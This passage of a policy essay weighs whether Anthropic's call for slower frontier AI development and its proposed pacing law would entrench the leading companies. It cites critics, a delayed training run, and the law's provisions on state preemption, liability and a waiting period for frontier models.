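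Critics who favor much stricter rules distrust the companies too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. A leading company may well favor a slowdown, since it keeps the companies in roughly their present order. Karpf also thinks that Amodei's concern, however sincere, was not strong enough to make him delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

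Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge in November, when it delayed a training run and adopted a waiting period without any law requiring it to. The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay buys very little time, so the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to make large sacrifices. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

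The content of the proposed law is a better guide to whether it would serve the incumbents. Companies trying to capture a regulator would probably ask for one weak federal rule that cancels stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits once they comply with it. Amodei opposes both. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and AI companies to stay liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have followed every regulation. The waiting period would also apply only to frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would delay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first and would not affect a small company with an ordinary model. Mandatory evaluators and risk assessments could still be a heavy burden for a newcomer that reached the frontier, but a law could reduce it by funding the evaluators through a levy on the largest developers.
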